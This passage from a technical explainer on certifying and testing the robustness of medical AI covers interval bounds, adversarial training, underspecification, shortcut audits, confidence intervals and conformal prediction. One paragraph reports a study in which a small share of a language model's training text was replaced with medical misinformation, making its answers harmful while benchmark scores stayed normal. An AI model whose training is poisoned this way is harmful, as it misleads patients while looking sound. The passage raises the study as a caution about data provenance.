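|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can move one pixel across its whole range or 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 grey levels each. Darkening every pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image by ten grey levels is a change of length 8.8. A slightly dimmer scanner lamp can therefore change the image of a slide by more than any radius in the table.

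### Interval bounds

Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of testing it on samples. Its simplest form replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network.

Suppose a tiny network takes two readings, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5. One unit computes a = x₁ − x₂, another computes b = x₁ − 2x₂, and both replace negative results with zero, as units in many networks do. The final score is 2a − b, and a positive score means "irregular rhythm". The unaltered readings give a score of 1.

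| | Each reading may change by 0.1 | Each reading may change by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| a | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| b, before negatives become zero | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| b, afterwards | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Score | 0.3 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 1.8 |

For example, the smallest a combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂ (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3). For changes of up to 0.1, the score stays above zero, which proves that the answer can't change. For changes of up to 0.2, the range includes negative scores, so the method gives no certificate.

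The answer is also safe at 0.2, because no allowed pair of readings can produce a score below 0.2. The method misses this because its lower bound combines the smallest a, which needs x₂ = 0.7, with the largest b, which needs x₂ = 0.3. This slack builds up from layer to layer, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that on deep networks the ranges often become too wide to be useful. Slower methods get tighter ranges by tracking how the quantities depend on each other. Exact methods always find the right answer, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

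Developers can also build a network with a fixed limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 2 and the score is 1 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, points out that they provide the certificate in a single run.

### Certificates for medical data

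*When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of devices that read brain signals, notes that most practical tests of these methods have used everyday images and standard benchmarks. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) was the first to certify programs that outline structures in medical images. It combined smoothing with a second model that removes the added noise before the program processes the image. Pramana and colleagues also add smoothing to their question-answering model, but the 84.45% they report is accuracy under an attack and is not certified.

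Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, set out to certify a model's confidence instead of its answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases in which it is 80% confident. The researchers group cases by confidence and limit the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

largest gap ≤ measured gap + allowance for chance + steepest slope × radius

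The slope is how fast confidence changes as the input changes. Suppose a group of 1,000 images has a measured gap of 0.03. The allowance for chance is then 0.043. With a slope of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, whose product is 0.05, the limit is 0.03 + 0.043 + 0.05, or about 0.12.

The tests covered 11 sets of medical images at a radius of 0.1, with random noise and four kinds of attack. On the eight sets where the test images resembled those used to calculate the limits, the limits held for 90 to 99% of the groups. On the other three sets they held less often, and for ResNet-18, a common network, they held for only 23 to 57% of the groups. The method doesn't change the model, so accuracy on clean images stays the same.

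The limits were also loose. For two of the networks, they differed from the actual gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. With a difference that large, a model that is 90% confident might be right only half the time without exceeding its limit. The method is not a strict proof either, because it measures the slope only at the original image, and confidence could change faster nearby. A radius of 0.1 is also small. Spread evenly over a 28 × 28 grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows each pixel to change by less than one of 255 grey levels.

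### A heart attack shorter than the noise

A certificate can cover too much if its radius is too large. In a heart trace, the ST segment is the short stretch of each beat after the main spike. If it is higher than normal, the patient may be having a heart attack that needs urgent treatment.

Suppose a device takes 500 readings a second for ten seconds, or 5,000 in all. It records ten heartbeats, and 40 readings in each beat belong to the ST segment, for a total of 400. If a heart attack raises these 400 readings by 0.1 mV, the length of the change is 0.1 × √400, or 2.0 mV. Ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 mV affects all 5,000 readings, so its length is about 0.03 × √5,000, or 2.1 mV.

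Any radius large enough to cover the noise therefore also covers the change caused by the heart attack. If a detector correctly calls a healthy trace normal and has a certified radius of 2.1 mV for that trace, it is guaranteed to still call the trace normal after the heart attack has raised it. Limiting the largest change to any single reading instead doesn't help, because noise will shift about four of the 5,000 readings by more than 0.1 mV.

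A cardiologist can tell the two changes apart because noise moves readings up and down at random, while the heart attack raises the same part of every beat. Averaged over the 400 readings, the noise shrinks to about 0.0015 mV and the elevation is still 0.1 mV. The length of a change does not reflect this difference in pattern. *ECGadv* (2019) found that people judge how similar two heart traces look more by the smoothness of the difference than by its length.

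Randomised smoothing is unlikely to reach a radius of 2.1 mV in practice. With 100,000 copies, the radius can be at most about 3.8 times σ, so 2.1 mV needs noise of about 0.56 mV on every reading. The heart traces in the earlier noise test had a signal power of 0.04 mV², so this noise would give them a signal-to-noise ratio of about −9 dB. The detector in that test already missed 38% of cases at 0 dB, where the noise is weaker. With σ at 0.03 mV, the largest possible radius is 0.11 mV, which is far too small to cover either the heart attack or the ordinary noise.

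### Excessive invariance

A model is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the input changes enough to change the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits that had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within this limit so that people would read them as different digits, for example turning a 3 into a 5. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program, but on only 12% of those altered by hand.

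Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were more easily misled in this way than undefended ones, so the large radius of 0.4, nearly half of a pixel's range, does not fully explain the result. They also show that no single radius solves the problem, because a small radius leaves out large but harmless changes, such as noise in a heart trace, while a large radius includes small changes that matter. A distance measure that always ranked harmless changes as closer than harmful ones would avoid this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

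### Certificates for clinically defined changes

Developers can instead certify an algorithm against changes described in clinical or physical terms. Breathing, for example, makes a heart trace drift slowly up and down. A developer can describe the drift by its height, add a layer at the front of the network that applies drift of a given height to the trace, and carry the range from 0 to 0.2 mV through the network as an interval. Drift of 0.2 mV has a length of 10 mV, five times the length of the change made by the heart attack. The certificate still doesn't cover the heart attack, because a slow wave can't raise only the ST segments.

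*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a task of this kind for uneven shading, a common fault in MRI, but used small everyday photographs. Sixteen numbers described the shading, so the verifiers had to handle 16 ranges instead of one for every pixel. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) covers smooth bending and stretching of an image. Some variants of smoothing described in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) certify a region that reaches further in some directions than in others, so the region could in principle exclude an ST elevation.

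The same approach can prove that an answer changes when it should. Starting from a healthy trace, the developer would try to prove that the detector reports every added ST elevation between 0.1 and 0.3 mV. Borderline cases need a margin. If the device's amplification can be off by 10%, an elevation of 0.095 mV may appear as 0.104 mV, which is above the 0.1 mV cutoff, so no single answer is right for all the possible readings.

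For algorithms with only a few inputs, developers can prove broader properties. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) verifies the safety of a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The device's neural network takes five values (the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), and the proof combines the network's behaviour with the equations for how the system changes over time. Such proofs are harder for images, because an image has thousands of values and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a tumour.

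Like a list of corruptions, a clinically defined certificate covers only the kinds of change it specifies. A certificate for drift doesn't cover a loose electrode, and adding more kinds of change makes the proof harder. The proof also usually covers only changes to the model's input. In CT or MRI, the software that computes the image can turn a small change in the scanner's measurements into a larger one before the certificate applies.

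### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same for inputs near this one, but not that the answer is correct. A program that labels every slide "no cancer" has an unlimited radius, even though it misses every cancer. Similarly, if a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies normal, its radius is 1.16 at σ = 0.5 whether or not the patient is healthy.

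Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases for which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test scans right, and at the chosen radius it certifies 700 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Its certified accuracy is 70%. For a new patient, a doctor sees only the answer and the radius, not whether the answer is correct. The certificate is useful evidence here, because about 4% of the 730 certified answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But researchers calculate the 4% by comparing answers with known diagnoses, and no proof about the network can replace that comparison.

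## What training can guarantee

Certificates and attacks assess a finished network. Developers can also aim for robustness earlier, by changing the quantity that the training software minimises.

Training uses a loss L, the same measure of error that an attack tries to raise. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. In ordinary training, the software adjusts the network f to minimise the average loss over the training cases, each of which has an input x and a label y. Developers who want robustness can change this objective in several ways:

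| Objective | What the software minimises | Where the benefit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Average of L(f(x), y) | New cases from the same population |
| Augmentation | Average of L(f(x), y) + λ L(f(g(x)), y) | The alterations g |
| Adversarial training | Average of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Changes no larger than ε |
| Worst-group loss | Largest average of L(f(x), y) in any group | Any mix of the named groups |

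### What each objective covers

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, g(x), and keeps the original labels. The weight λ sets how much the copies count. A network trained on images with raised contrast learns to handle raised contrast, but may not learn to handle blur. The alteration must leave the diagnosis unchanged. Mirroring a photograph of a mole is harmless, but mirroring chest X-rays teaches a network to ignore which side the heart is on, and a few patients have their heart on the right instead of the left.

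Adversarial training alternates between finding the most harmful change δ to each training image and adjusting the network to lower the loss on the altered images, so researchers call it a min-max problem. The benefit applies only to changes within the limit ε, under the measure of size the developer chose.

Minimising the loss of the worst group protects small groups that an average hides. Take a hospital that examines 900 patients on scanner A and 100 on scanner B, with the error rate as the loss:

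| | Error on A | Error on B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Network 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 12% |

Network 1 is better by average error, but network 2 is better by worst-group error. If the hospital later examines half its patients on each scanner, the average error rises to 17.5% for network 1 but only to 10% for network 2. Network 2's average error can't exceed 12% for any mix of the two groups, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. This limit assumes that each scanner continues to be used for the same kinds of patients. It doesn't cover a third scanner, or children on scanner A if developers didn't make them a separate group. A large network can also memorise its training cases until the loss is close to zero in every group, so developers have to measure each group's error on new cases.

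### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can make a network ignore useful information. For example, one pattern that indicates a disease might brighten its pixels by ten grey levels, and a fainter one by two. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to four levels can reduce the strong pattern's brightening to six levels, but can turn the faint pattern's brightening into two levels of darkening. A network trained against this attacker does best to ignore the faint pattern, even though that pattern helps with unaltered images.

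Mouton and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when trained to withstand changes of up to four grey levels. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The image damage in their tests included blur, noise and compression.

| Images | Training | Unaltered images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
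| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points across all five datasets. It raised performance on damaged images by 8 to 33 points in most datasets, but pneumonia X-rays were an exception.

Which network is better depends on what share of the images are damaged. For the tissue images, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.47 points on unaltered images and raises it by 20.89 points on damaged ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 37% of the images are damaged this badly. For the retinal scans, the threshold is 24%. A laboratory with few poor images would therefore get more correct answers from the ordinary network. Augmentation with blur and noise might offer a better trade-off than either, but Mouton and colleagues acknowledge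 that they did not try it.

### Aiming for robustness and reaching it

A trained network may not meet its training objective. The accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained network for tissue images fell from 76.08% to 57.45% under an attack that stayed within the four grey levels used in training. The search for harmful changes during training took only ten steps per image, so it may have missed the worst ones. Even a perfect search would have covered only the training images, not the test images. Like any accuracy measured under attack, 57.45% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and adversarial training doesn't provide a certificate of robustness.

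*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with six alternatives on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. Its own method, RTDA, combines adversarial training with data augmentation. RTDA minimises the loss on attacked images and adds a penalty when the network gives different probabilities for an image, a randomly altered copy and an attacked copy.

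The researchers attacked the networks and also changed the contrast of the test images. For ultrasound, they included low contrast, which can occur when an operator presses the probe too hard. They measured performance under changed contrast with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a patient who has the disease, a predicted probability of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04, and a probability of 0.3 gives 0.49.

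No method was best at everything. On the X-rays, adversarial training alone withstood strong attacks slightly better than RTDA, by 3 to 5 points, but did badly when the contrast changed. Augmentation alone handled contrast changes best but was more vulnerable to attack. RTDA came first or second in most comparisons and did not reduce ordinary accuracy on X-rays or mammograms. On ultrasound, both RTDA and adversarial training reduced it somewhat.

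The contrast test favours every method with augmentation, because those networks had trained on the same kind of contrast change. It confirms that augmentation works for the alterations used in training, but gives little information about how the networks would handle a new scanner. For the ultrasound results, the researchers also don't say whether they kept all the frames from each video together in either the training or the test data. If they didn't, the networks may have recognised patients from the training data.

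The mammogram results also raise doubts about the attack. Even the ordinary network stayed above 50% accuracy until the attack was more than 30 times as strong as the one used in training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that such large images are harder to attack. The search may instead have missed harmful changes, in which case the figures overstate the robustness of every network. Repeating the attack with more steps and several search methods would help to show which explanation is right.

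### Augmentation chosen for the task

Augmentation helps mainly with the alterations it includes, so developers have to guess which ones to include for a given hospital's images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model to do part of this work. The developer tells ModelAuditor where they plan to use a network, and it chooses suitable tests from 22 kinds of alteration, runs them and recommends augmentations for retraining. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs less than half a dollar.

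The ModelAuditor paper compares the program's advice with no augmentation and with AutoAugment, an existing, fixed set of image alterations optimised on everyday photographs. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, networks trained without augmentation had an AUC about 7% lower than on familiar slides, and ModelAuditor's advice recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy. If the AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.88, recovering 15% of the loss would raise it only to about 0.89. The paper also states that the program recovered most of the lost performance, which is inconsistent with the 15% figure.

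The results on skin images are better evidence for choosing augmentations by task. Networks trained with AutoAugment on images from Vienna did worse on images from an Australian practice than networks trained without augmentation, while those trained with ModelAuditor's choices did better. One plausible reason is that AutoAugment reduces the number of colours in some images, and colour helps to distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole. The experiment doesn't show that a language model is needed to choose the augmentations, because the researchers didn't test any picked by a dermatologist.

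The program's written conclusions need checking too. In an audit of a prize-winning melanoma classifier, sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47 after a modest change in brightness. According to the program's summary, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it misses more than half.

### Equal scores, different networks

Most networks start training with random parameters, and the training data may not determine their final values. For example, a simple model might score chest X-rays by adding one weight if there is a shadow on the lung and another if there is a metal token. In the training data, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. The target score is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

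Because the shadow and the token always occur together, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays as the random start made it:

| | Starting weights (shadow, token) | Weights after training | Score for a sick patient without a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Run 2 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both models classify every case in ordinary test data correctly. At a hospital that doesn't use tokens, the model from run 1 still detects the sick patient, but the model from run 2 doesn't.

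*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The pneumonia detector's shortcut was a different problem, since it raised the score on internal tests and would probably have returned with every retraining. An underspecified procedure may be able to return a better model with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data, but nothing in the procedure favors that model.

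Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye damage differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two networks had about equally good calibration on the familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

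Their evidence on skin types is weaker. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance was an unlikely explanation only for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour (p = 0.03). The researchers tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time. They call the finding exploratory.

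A third experiment used 15 networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records and scored about the same on ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data, so developers might have avoided dependence on it without losing performance on such data.

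### Testing the training procedure

The random start can also determine what happens to an individual patient when nothing about the hospital has changed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, changing only the random start of the last layer. Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment, statistical tests showed only two to be worse than the best in their group. This doesn't show that the others were equally good. With breast ultrasound, accuracy differed by up to 16 points within a group, but the test set was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

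The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. A single dissenting network is enough for an image to count, so these shares overstate how often two networks disagree. The flip rate, which Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define as the share of pairs of retrained models that make different decisions about a patient, is more informative. If k of B models flag the patient,

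flip rate = 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1))

With one dissenter among 50 networks the rate is 4%, and with an even split it is 51%.

Miller and Blume also measured how much a patient's predicted risk changes when a model is retrained. They trained each type of model 100 times on 500 simulated patients and looked at people with a true risk of 40 to 50%. When only the random start changed, the middle 95% of a neural network's estimates for one person spanned about 14 percentage points. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, gave the same estimate every time when they fitted it with a method that uses no random numbers. When each run used new training patients, the ranges were 49 points for the network and 26 for logistic regression. The effect of the random start on the network was less than a third as large as that of new training data in this example, although Miller and Blume call the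 two effects comparable.

A wide range of risk estimates doesn't always change a treatment decision. In predicting deaths after a heart attack, the neural network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients. Those estimates were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so most of the variation didn't move patients across it.

Miller and Blume therefore prefer the simpler model when accuracy is about equal. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger network can be more consistent if it is also more accurate. On retinal scans, a larger version of one network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. The two positions are compatible because networks that make fewer errors can disagree on fewer images.

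Developers should therefore test the training procedure by training several networks from different random starts and running the same stress tests on each. The spread of the results shows how much performance depends on the random start. They also have to test the network they release, because it may perform poorly on images from a new camera even if ten networks did well on average. Each retraining produces another network, so an update needs new tests even if the data and code are unchanged.

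Claims that one product beats another should also account for variation between random starts. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation when estimating the chance that such a claim is false. If two equally good training procedures produce networks whose accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single network from the first will beat one from the second by at least a point about 24% of the time.

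A hospital can also use several networks and send a doctor the cases on which they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this made the remaining answers more accurate and more stable. But it creates extra work for doctors and can't catch errors that all the networks share.

### Faults in the training data

All these objectives take the labels as given. How much a wrong label matters depends on the pattern of errors and on the decision threshold. If a tenth of all labels are flipped at random, a model with plenty of data learns the probability

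0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

for a patient whose true probability of disease is p. At a threshold of 50% this does no harm, because 0.1 + 0.8p exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does. But a screening program with a threshold of 10% would flag everyone, because even a patient with no chance of disease gets 0.1.

Systematic labelling errors are harder to notice. If the pathologists who labelled the slides overlooked most of the small tumours, the network learns to classify small tumours as healthy tissue. A test set labelled by the same pathologists would count those classifications as correct. Neither augmentation nor adversarial training would help, since both keep the original label.

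When data are imbalanced, a network can ignore a rare disease and still have a low average loss. If 1% of patients have the disease, developers can count each diseased case 99 times, so that both groups have equal weight. This multiplies the predicted odds by 99, so a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 50%. Dividing the odds by 99 afterwards corrects this. Weighting can't add information, however, so if the data include only ten diseased patients, the network still has only ten examples of the disease to learn from.

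In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants false training cases. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing a very small share of a language model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to give harmful answers. The poisoned model still did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard medical tests. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that training data is clean, so developers need to know where their data came from.

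### Searching the data for shortcuts

Detectors for single image properties, such as sharpness, can find some shortcuts before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader method, G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

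utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If half of the images in a dataset show cancer, the uncertainty about whether an image shows cancer is 1 bit. If two cameras each took half the images, and cancer appears in 80% of one camera's images and 20% of the other's, knowing which camera took an image reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The camera's utility is then 0.28. Drenkow and colleagues also correct the utility score for chance.

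Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. To measure it, the researchers train a network to guess the attribute and calculate how much its guesses reveal about the true value. If most images of cancer came from one camera, the network could guess the camera by recognising cancer. Where the disease affects the image, they therefore train separate networks on images with and without the disease.

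An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures, because a diagnostic network can't exploit a useful attribute that it can't detect. The researchers applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task of separating malignant from benign conditions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
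| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height and width can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover the original size.

A utility of 0.05 is large enough to matter. If two cameras were equally common and half the images were malignant, it would mean that about 63% of one camera's images show cancer and 37% of the other's. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with the same utility to the training images, then reversed its relation to cancer in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, since a new hospital is unlikely to reverse the relation completely.

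A high rank doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because some attributes carry real medical information. In a set of intensive-care records, for example, a missing temperature reading was easy to detect. The gap may reflect a hospital's routine or how ill the patient was, and clinicians have to judge which.

G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. Doctors often place a ruler beside a suspicious mole or mark it with ink, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied heavily on the ink. The collection's records list neither rulers nor ink, so someone would have to label them in the images before G-AUDIT could rank them alongside attributes that indicate which camera was used.

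## What a test set can guarantee

A held-out test set can support a guarantee about a model's average performance on patients it has not yet been tested on, whereas a certified radius covers the model's answer for a single input. The strength of the test-set guarantee depends on how many cases the set includes and where they came from.

### The interval around a result

Suppose an algorithm detects 90 of the 100 cancers in a test set. Its true sensitivity, the share it would detect among all such patients, probably differs from 90%, because another 100 patients with cancer would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit the result.

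If an algorithm detects 90 of 100 cancers, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%. The interval excludes values that would make this result too unlikely. If the true sensitivity were 82.4%, the algorithm would detect 90 or more of the 100 cancers only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95.1%, it would detect 90 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If testers always calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

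| Cancers detected | Measured sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The width of the confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases only narrow it to about a third of its width. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so if 1% of patients have cancer, a test set with 1,000 cancers needs about 100,000 patients.

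An algorithm that detects every cancer in a test set may still miss others. If it misses a share p of all cancers, it detects n cancers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test without a miss rules out only miss rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 cancers without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 cancers without a miss.

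### What the interval takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 cancers are slides from 20 patients, five from each, and the algorithm always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test effectively contains 20 cases. The interval is then 68% to 99% instead of 82% to 95%. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* makes the same point about cough recordings, where the effective number of cases is closer to the number of people than to the number of recordings. In microscopy, *PathoSafe* reports that when a guarantee was calculated as if every cell were an independent case, it held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data.

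The labels also have to be correct. Each wrong label can change the count of correct answers by at most one, so if 3% of the labels are wrong and the measured accuracy is 95%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Adding cases doesn't reduce this uncertainty if the same people label them in the same way.

Reusing a test set to choose between models makes the chosen model's result too favourable. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a network on the same 100 cancers and release the best one. If every version has a true sensitivity of 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will detect about 95 cancers on average. The developers can correct this by testing the chosen version once on fresh cases.

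The interval applies only to the population that supplied the test cases, so by itself it guarantees nothing about performance at a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients.

### Results for smaller groups

A test set large enough to measure performance across all patients may be too small to measure it for women, older people or an ethnic minority. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita et al., 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also reported the product's performance in each group. The review found no evidence that newer studies report group results more often, or that sponsorship by the manufacturer makes a difference.

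An overall figure leaves a lot of room for differences between groups. If a group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/x

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Published sensitivities for Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were women, sensitivity would be 100% for men but only 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, for women. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, it could be zero.

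These are mathematical limits and don't show that the program works worse for women. In the calculation, x should be the group's share of patients with the disease, but Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients. If women were only 30% of patients with the disease, the limit for them would be 47%.

The reviewers also calculated how many patients a study of tuberculosis detection needs to compare men and women. They describe the calculation as a confidence interval, but the formula in their supplement gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, here with sensitivities of 95% and 85%:

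(1.96 √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 140

Each sex therefore needs about 140 patients with tuberculosis. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, the test set needs 1,400 men and 1,400 women, but one dataset with this rate had only 1,232 people in total. Another, in which 0.2% of 3,047 people had tuberculosis, would have needed more than 85,000 people of each sex. Fourteen of the 21 datasets were probably too small. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would take roughly four times as many patients.

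Researchers could combine several small studies to reach these numbers, but only if each study reports its results by group. Regulators' documents don't provide these results either, at least in Japan, where *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products it examined.

### Split conformal prediction

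A confidence interval describes how well an algorithm does overall, which gives a doctor little help with an uncertain case. Conformal prediction turns each answer into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Researchers call this share the coverage. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside labelled cases that played no part in training. With 499 such calibration cases and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

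1. For each calibration case, calculate a score, usually 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model found the correct label unlikely.
2. Sort the 499 scores and take the one at position (499 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 450th smallest, as the threshold. If the position isn't a whole number, round it up.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible label would have, and put every label whose score is no higher than the threshold into the set.

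If the threshold is 0.6, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Patient | Benign | Low-grade cancer | High-grade cancer | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Low-grade |
| B | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Low-grade, high-grade |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Empty |

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. The score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 500 scores. It has a 450/500, or 90%, chance of being among the 450 smallest, in which case the prediction set contains the true label. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

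The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model gives the correct labels high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. A model with no predictive ability can reach 90% coverage by listing nearly every diagnosis for nearly every patient, so researchers should always report set size along with coverage.

### How many calibration cases are enough

A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, the calculated position is higher than the number of scores, so every set has to include all labels. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% target requires at least 999.

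These minimum numbers are misleadingly low. The 90% is an average over patients and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on images of colon tissue. With ten cases in each calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 cases.

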